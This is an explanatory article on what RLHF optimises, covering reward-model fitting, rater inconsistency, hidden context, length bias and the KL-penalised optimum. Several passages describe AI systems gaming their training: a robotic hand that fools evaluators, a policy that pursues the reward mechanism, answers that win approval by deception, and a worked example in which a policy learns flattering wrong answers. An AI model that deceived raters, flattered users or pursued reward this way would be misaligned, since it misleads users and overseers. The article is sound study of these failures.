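# What reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises when it makes a language model an assistant

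## How preference training turns a text predictor into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and video games. Since 2022 it has been one of the main ways companies turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare answers, a second network learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

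People disagree about what reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises. What developers want, what raters choose and what the reward model scores highly can differ, and the trained model may acquire tendencies that match none of them. The usual short answer, "human preferences", leaves out these differences. Understanding where they arise requires knowing the steps of the training.

### What a base model does with a question

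A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a passage one token at a time, as Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). A base model is a language model trained only to predict text.

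A base model treats a question as text to continue. Sometimes the likeliest continuation is an answer, but often it is something else, because on the web a question may appear in an exam paper, a list of essay topics or a rambling forum post. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model at the time. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and going on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is quite a good guess at how a page of writing exercises would continue. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the prompt came from a random webpage.

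Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model can have most of the knowledge needed to answer a question and still not respond with an answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got assistant-like behaviour from a base model without further training by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's text. The model continued in the same manner. OpenAI described its own training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training.

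Askell and colleagues worried, however, that a prompted model would only imitate the helpful people in its training text, and might for instance imply that it could book a flight. They wanted a model that was honest about its own abilities.

### Where the method came from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and its environment returns a numerical reward, such as points in a game. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody knows how to write a points system for a good explanation. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced the environment's reward with the choices of a person who picked the better of two short clips of behaviour. The paper used this method to train simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games.

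Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started with a model already trained on written summaries, then collected people's comparisons of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues produced the classic version of the pipeline by extending it from this single task to the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. They named the resulting models InstructGPT.

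### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the moon-landing request is among the training prompts. (The answers in this walk-through are invented, except for InstructGPT's at the end.)

The pipeline starts by training the model to imitate good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to write answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the moon landing, a contractor might write three short sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the Moon. The model then trains on these answers by next-token prediction, as before, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. From here on, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. A policy in this case is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. After fine-tuning, it gives most of the probability to attempts to explain the moon landing and very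 little to further exercises.

Next, contractors compare answers to about 33,000 prompts. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a child, and the policy generates four answers. The first is plain and correct. The second is correct but full of terms like "lunar module". The third is cheerful but wrongly claims that the astronauts stayed for a week. The fourth asks for an explanation of gravity instead of answering. The contractor ranks the plain answer first and the request about gravity last. The contractor puts the cheerful answer above the technical one because it suits a child and the contractor does not check how long the crew stayed. Ranking answers takes less effort than writing them, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) count among the method's advantages in *Open Problems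 and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The rankings then serve as training data for a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until answers the contractors preferred tend to get higher numbers than those they passed over. For the moon prompt, it has to score the plain explanation above the cheerful one, and the cheerful one above the technical one, without being given the reasons for that order. Once trained, it can score answers that no person has read.

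Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train the policy. OpenAI's data for this step held about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy answers a prompt, such as one about the moon landing, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy slightly, making answers that score better than expected more probable and answers that score worse less probable. These small changes add up over many rounds. A penalty, whose formula is given in a later section, usually discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process, although most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had only been through the imitation step.

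InstructGPT answered the moon-landing request, though without much historical detail. Its reply began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and ended with the pictures going back to Earth for everyone to see.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The contractors need to know what to look for. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and many others in the field, including Ouyang and colleagues, adopted this definition.

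- Helpful means that the assistant makes a clear attempt at the task or question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details it lacks, and ideally redirects a misguided request, such as one for a way to build a website in assembly language.
- Honest means that it gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. It also has to be honest about its own abilities and, as far as it has the information, about its own internal state.
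- Harmless means that it does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the criteria conflict whenever a user wants help harming someone else, and that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures. All three criteria are at least somewhat subjective, so whoever deploys the assistant is responsible for how they are interpreted. The interface that Askell and colleagues built also typically made users choose the more "helpful and honest" of two responses. A single choice cannot record that one answer was more helpful but less honest, as with the cheerful moon answer.

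In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues described the definition as pragmatic, and called the 2021 work "step zero" and their own "step one". They reported progress, but also a general worry that their techniques might align models only "on the surface".

### Post-training in 2026

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after text prediction, and human comparisons are now one ingredient among several. Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss public institutions, shows how far a recipe can move from that of 2022, since neither its preference stage nor its stage based on written principles needs people to compare answers. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) still begin with imitation, then use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check by comparing a mathematical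 result with the known solution, running code against tests or verifying that a reply obeys a formatting rule. For the preference stage, they took the prompts from a public collection, discarded its responses and preference labels, and had another language model grade new answers. The smaller model also went through the stage based on written principles, in which an AI judge reads each answer alongside the project's charter and writes suggestions for improving the answer.

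The AI judge at first graded truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. Xu and colleagues found the four grades so highly correlated that they kept only helpfulness for the part of training where the model generates its own answers. This saves time, but honesty then counts in that part of training only as far as the helpfulness grade reflects it.

Other developers mix the ingredients differently:

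- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with no RLHF at all. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data allows an automatic check of correctness, and its developers did not want the noise of a learned reward model.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps the name RLHF for training against an existing open reward model, with no new human labels.
- Another approach gives an AI judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combines its verdicts into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents this as a way to reach open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer, at the price of heavy dependence on the judge's quality.
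- For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that post-training aimed at the values in a published "constitution". Anthropic also engages crowd workers for what it calls preference selection.

Even reasoning models, which get a great deal of training on problems with checkable answers, are still trained with large amounts of RLHF, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

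The outputs of one stage can also become training examples for another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers alternated imitation and reinforcement learning twice, using the best outputs of one round as examples to imitate in the next. A model can also learn from another model's preference training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that, before its own RLHF began, the model was trained on successful outputs from several reinforcement learning and RLHF runs of a larger model, Muse Spark.

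All this makes the effect of "RLHF" hard to isolate, and Xu and colleagues give unusually direct evidence of this. They took the smaller Apertus model after imitation training and trained copies of it further in different ways. The table gives the scores on IFEval and Multi-IF, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Training after imitation | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
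| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| AI-judged preferences between other models' answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| AI-judged preferences between the model's own answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Automatically checked rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Checked rewards, then AI-judged preferences between its own answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Training on a judge's opinions and training on a program's checks each raised IFEval scores by nearly six points. Using both raised them by 9.4 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the credit can't be cleanly divided. Preferences between other models' answers left IFEval scores flat, so the source of the compared answers also mattered. Someone who had only a finished assistant and its base model could not discover any of this. Claims about what RLHF does to a model are therefore much stronger when they rest on versions from before and after a single stage, or on runs that differ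 only in the reward.

### Four answers to the title question

The pipeline contains several things that one could mean by "what RLHF optimises":

- the intended goal, which is what developers want, for example an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless;
- human approval, which is what raters endorse, with the instructions, knowledge and time they have;
- the learned reward, which is the reward model's score;
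- whatever the trained model itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

During reinforcement learning, only the learned reward is used to update the policy. The intended goal and the raters' approval affect the update only to the extent that the reward reflects them. Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy, and each step can introduce a gap between the intended goal and what the model learns to do.

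Feedback collection replaces the intended goal with human approval. In the moon example, this does harm when the contractor ranks a false but charming answer above a true but stiff one. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object. Its evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. In another experiment they describe, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. It also matters whose approval is collected. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values". When an AI judge does the grading, its verdict replaces human approval, and the same question arises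 about the judge.

Casper and colleagues also sort such problems by whether better practice could fix them. They class careless mistakes by raters as tractable. A problem is fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They put the fact that people can be misled in this second group, because an answer that wins approval by deception gets the same reward as one that deserves it.

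Fitting the reward model replaces human approval with a learned score, and many scoring rules can fit the same set of comparisons. If the moon answers the contractors preferred all happened to be short, a rule that rewards clarity for children and a rule that rewards brevity would fit equally well, even if the contractors made no mistakes. But the two rules would score responses to a request for a detailed history of the Apollo programme very differently. Casper and colleagues give a more realistic example. If a base model's correct answers also tend to sound confident, the reward model can learn that confidence is good, and training will then reinforce confidence.

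Policy optimisation leaves a further gap, between the learned reward and what the finished model pursues. Training favours policies that score well, but a policy that scores well does not necessarily have a high score as its goal. Casper and colleagues point out that even with a perfectly correct reward, a policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently if that goal was correlated with the right one during training. They mention a scenario from Shah and colleagues in 2022, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that administers the reward. It is also possible that the policy does not pursue anything and remains a text predictor with new habits. A model that has learned to explain things to children and a model that has learned to produce whatever earns a high score could give the same answer about the moon landing and receive the same reward. To tell them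 apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which the answer that explains well differs from the answer that scores well.

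## What raters' choices tell the reward model

A rater's choice records only that the rater preferred one answer to another, whereas the reward model gives every answer a score. Developers usually turn choices into scores with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

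P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer's score is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

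Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each comparison, training calculates the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores, then adjusts the network to increase it. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The adjustment is large if the network scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one, and tiny if it already scored the chosen answer much higher. When many raters compare answers A and B and a share p of them picks A, the best-fitting value of A's score minus B's is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1 if 73 out of 100 pick A. Developers often collect only one judgement per pair, so in practice the network pools evidence from similar answers.

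The strength of a preference affects the reward model only through how often raters choose one answer over the other. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale that raters used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. But almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so an answer rejected as dangerous gets the same label as one rejected as slightly wordy.

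All this works as intended if each answer has a single value, the same for every rater on every day, which raters perceive with some random error. They then often disagree about answers that are nearly equal and seldom about answers that are far apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of assumptions "noisily rational" choice. The differences between scores must also add up: if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. No set of scores can therefore represent raters who favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

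The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms can be described as maximising one number, called utility. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. A reward model fitted to their choices can still rank answers well, though how much the errors matter depends on which assumption fails and how.

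### Whether a choice expresses a preference

People will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were barely correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI systems. They arrange raters' responses along a range:

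- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. It carries no information about values.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but a different wording or a different day could produce another answer.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and fits the person's other attitudes.

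They add a separate category for measurement artefacts, such as a rater misreading the task.

To see where real responses fall, Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, people from many countries rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found inconsistency in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100, and a reworded version of the same request a score of 0.

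They then sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, classing 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were already known to be inconsistent, so the figures do not mean that over half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended partly on the content, since wildly varying scores for a greeting are non-attitudes almost by definition.

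The result with the clearest practical consequence is that less consistent raters were more permissive about harm. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest, and removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency in this dataset therefore does not simply cancel out. But the filtered labels may not be better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, and keeping such raters will raise the average whether or not they have thought harder about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

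A second kind of test checks whether people stick to a choice they have just made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a design from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, and picked the better answer in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the 20 trials, that page showed the rejected answer.

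Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four. One participant had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title, the "morning star", by referring to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

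This is limited evidence about training data, because the swap came after the choice, when a real annotation platform would already have stored the original label. The page had no side-by-side view, and a participant who noticed something odd may have assumed a glitch and carried on. Some sign of awareness appeared in 40% of participants, and some justifications matched the answer originally chosen. The experiment does show that people can defend a choice they did not make, so a written justification is poor evidence of a firm preference. Participants in the same study also agreed with the choices already recorded in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more direct evidence about the labels.

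Random error has a fairly mild effect on the fit. Suppose 90% of choices favour A over B, which gives A a lead of 2.2. If one label in five is then swapped at random, A's share falls to 74% and its lead halves to about 1.05, but A stays ahead. Wu found much the same with real reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels. Halving the average lead took about 16% swapped labels in a small network and 33% in a larger one. With 10% swapped, the smaller network's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watches only accuracy would probably not notice the errors. Errors on close calls did more harm. Swapping the 30% of labels with the narrowest leads changed which answer the smaller network scored higher in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs.

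Raters' comparisons can still be useful when some preferences are unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Many comparisons are between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one, and people's preferences there are probably stable. Choosing between two concrete answers can also be easier than giving a harm score. Even inconsistent choices can be usable data, because someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a modestly higher score for A.

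Raters' choices give the reward model a good deal of information about large differences in accuracy but very little about small ones. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, modelled 115,396 choices from Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Another language model graded each answer's accuracy out of ten. With style held fixed, an answer graded 7 beats one graded 3 in 73% of choices, and an answer graded 0 almost never wins. But a perfect answer beats one graded 7 only 57% of the time. As models improve, more comparisons are likely to be between answers that differ only slightly in accuracy.

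### When raters want different things

Different people may also have firm preferences that conflict, but the Bradley-Terry fit still gives each answer one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score represents in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices then teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, even though a minority of users badly need to know about it.

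Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters' choices depend on hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer in the pool. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can learn any set of scores.

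At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each answer match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more wins gets the higher score. How much anyone gained or lost from an answer affects its score only through its wins.

Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a plain one. They all value the plain answer at 0.9. The flattering answer is worth 1.0 to 60% of them, but −5 to the other 40%, because the flattery harms them.

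| | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Value to 40% of raters | −5 | 0.9 |
| Average value | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Share of choices won, if raters make no errors | 60% | 40% |

If every rater always picks the answer they value more, the flattering answer wins 60% of comparisons. Its reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although its average value is far lower. This is because each rater's choice counts equally, whether they are in the majority that gains 0.1 from the flattering answer or the minority that loses 5.9.

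With a third answer in the pool, a curt one that everybody values at 0, the majority ranks the answers flattering, plain, curt, and the minority ranks them plain, curt, flattering. The flattering answer still wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival. The plain answer wins 40% against the flattering one but 100% against the curt one, an average of 70%, so it now gets the highest reward. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were in the pool, even when no rater changes their mind.

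This result depends heavily on the assumption that raters make no errors. If each rater instead chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values, the majority picks the flattering answer only 52% of the time, because they value it only 0.1 more than the plain one. The minority almost never picks it. The flattering answer then wins about 32% of choices overall, so the reward model correctly gives the plain answer the higher reward. For the flattering answer to stay ahead, the majority would have to choose it more than five times in six. Raters' inconsistency, which looked like pure loss in the previous section, therefore carries information about how much they care.

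Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied this noisier and more realistic case. They describe the single fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user, and compare the average benefit real users could have had with the average benefit they get from a policy trained for that mythical user. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply choices follow values. It can grow exponentially when training also limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, as RLHF normally does. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can avoid some loss. These are worst-case results, so little can be inferred from them about the typical loss.

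Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted reward ranks answers correctly, by average benefit, if disagreement is distributed around the average in the same way for every answer. That is plausible for ordinary differences of taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant and the flattering answer, where one option matters enormously to a few people. They also proved that no method can always recover the average from error-free comparisons alone, because these show which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

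A developer's own instructions can also introduce hidden context. In HH-RLHF, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the combined data do not show which instruction applied to each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part of the data and one on both parts together. The researchers tested all three models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful help.

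| Comparisons used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gave the higher score to a harmful answer a quarter of the time. Pooling two sets of instructions into one score produced this compromise, which nobody had asked for. Using a reward model that output a range of possible scores, and scoring each answer by the low end of its range, cut that rate to 13.4% with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

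The average may not always be the right target for developers. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count plays down extreme values, which protects the majority from a small group with very strong and perhaps dangerous wishes. Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, which comparisons don't provide. Still, someone should choose deliberately how to combine people's preferences, rather than accept the default set by the loss function, as happens in a standard pipeline.

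### Long and confident answers

Most raters share some habits, such as preferring answers with a particular surface feature, and hiring more raters does not remove the effect of these habits on the reward.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's assertiveness affects how people judge it. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked a sample for errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers, but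 this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

More recent data from Arena votes complicate this. Fradkin and colleagues found that, with accuracy, length and formatting held fixed, assertive wording slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, to about 49%, and tentative wording lowered it a little more. Users differed widely in their taste for both. The two studies tested different people on different models, and the older one used an extreme case, a model told to sound unsure. That experiment remains good evidence that a confident tone can hide mistakes from people who are checking for them, but the claim that raters in general reward confidence now looks too strong.

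The evidence on length is more consistent. In the Arena data, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time when accuracy is held fixed. That is a larger advantage than a perfect answer has over one graded 7 out of 10. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants and found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any of the other 11 text features measured. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual.

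Yet chosen answers may be hardly longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports averages of 956 and 940 characters in the preference data it examined. This is compatible with raters preferring longer answers, because the two answers in most of those pairs were nearly equal in length, which gave raters little chance to show that preference. A reward model can still learn from a slight tendency to choose longer answers. Even when trained on the original labels, Wu's reward models gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score.

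Raters' preference for longer answers is partly justified, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods of removing the effect of length from the reward. Both made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer. The paper also warns that suppressing length can push training towards other features that raters like, including expressed confidence and agreement with the user.

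Raters' preferences vary between datasets and between people. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), raters' choices do not favour polite answers in general Arena data, but they do in the other datasets it examined. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average user likes emoji but 46% of users dislike them, and that 9% prefer shorter answers. These are further cases of hidden context, and a single reward again combines the differing preferences by something like a vote.

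### Whether a preference measures value

Some critics would object to treating a score derived from raters' choices as a measure of what is valuable, even if the raters were consistent, agreed with each other and had no bias towards long answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that "preference" is too limited a concept, because it ranks one option above another without specifying in what respect it is better. People usually form preferences using richer ideas such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty, and those ideas determine what they would want in a new situation. A reward model trained on the preferences alone has to infer those ideas. Chen and colleagues' study of PRISM gives some support to this. They tried to represent attributes such as factuality and safety with measurable features of the text, and found that people who cared more about an attribute did not reliably give its feature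 more weight. The same people did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute, so their stated values were connected to their ratings in a way that simple properties of the text did not capture.

A second objection is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If the options were equal, a small improvement to one should decide the choice, and often it would not. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this, because two answers must either differ in score or tie. When a rater has to pick one anyway, the label does not show that the rater found them incomparable.

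Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace part of the problem to the mathematical origins of the optimisation methods, which assume a fixed reward, like the points in a game, whereas human preferences change with time and context. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises current methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

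Defenders of RLHF can treat a reward score as a rough tool for ranking answers rather than a theory of value, and it may be good enough for a summary of a news article. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They object to using the same tool for a general-purpose assistant, which also has to handle requests where people are unwilling to make those trade-offs. They propose instead that such an assistant follow standards for what a good assistant should do, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

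## What the optimiser does with the learned reward

A reward model that ranks most answers sensibly can still be a poor training target. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and some of the highest scores may go to answers that don't deserve them. How often the trained policy gives such answers depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Reward minus a penalty

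For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, usually the model after imitation training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones:

KL(π, π₀) = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives

If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. An answer that is now ten times as likely as before contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, each time the policy gives it. The weight β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence. In practice, developers subtract β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each answer's score and use PPO to maximise the result (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

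Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Someone who asked for a poem about autumn would get the same poem every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite milder versions in tasks including translation, summarisation and story generation, where researchers had seen text become less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers close to those of the starting policy. The reward model learned from similar answers, so its scores for them are more trustworthy.

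### The best policy for a given penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Since r(y) equals β ln(e^(r(y)/β)), the two terms combine into one:

−β × average of ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantity π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values for all the answers do not sum to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

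Suppose a user asks the policy to check a calculation that contains a mistake. The policy has three possible answers. A plain correct answer points out the mistake, a detailed correct one also explains how to fix it, and a flattering wrong one praises the calculation and confirms the result. The reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

| | Plain correct | Detailed correct | Flattering wrong | Average learned reward |
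|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 0.51 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 0.99 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, which turn the starting probabilities into 0.5, 0.49 and 0.54 before rescaling. At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The chance of a correct answer falls from 80% at the start to 65% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 0.25, while the average learned reward keeps rising. The optimisation has worked correctly. The only facts about each answer that the formula uses are its starting probability and its score, so an answer's truth matters only as far as it affects one of these.

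The penalty also determines how much damage an error in the reward does. If the flattering answer deserved a score of 0, the reward model has overrated it by one point. That error multiplies the answer's odds relative to each other answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 55 at β = 0.25. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the gap between what a policy would gain from an ideal reward and what it gains from the learned one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

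### Reward as evidence

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. In Korbak and colleagues' reading, the starting policy is the prior, e^(reward/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and notes that it was already known from earlier work on treating control as inference. In the example, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the prior odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25.

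On this reading, the optimum is a reweighted version of the original predictor, which explains why a trained policy can stay fluent and varied. The reading also separates two ways training can fail, since developers may define the wrong target distribution or fail to reach the right one. The flattering answer's 80% share comes from a wrong target, so a better training algorithm would not fix it.

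Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for the problem. They argue that maximising reward with no KL term leads to collapse, whereas methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This is a good argument about what keeps the text fluent, but it is weaker when β is small, because the posterior then puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring answer, as a pure reward maximiser would.

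The reward is "evidence" only about which answer to produce. A high score for the flattering answer does not make the user's calculation any more likely to be right, and the "posterior" can assign 80% probability to a false answer. The formula also does not settle whether the trained model has reward as a goal of its own.

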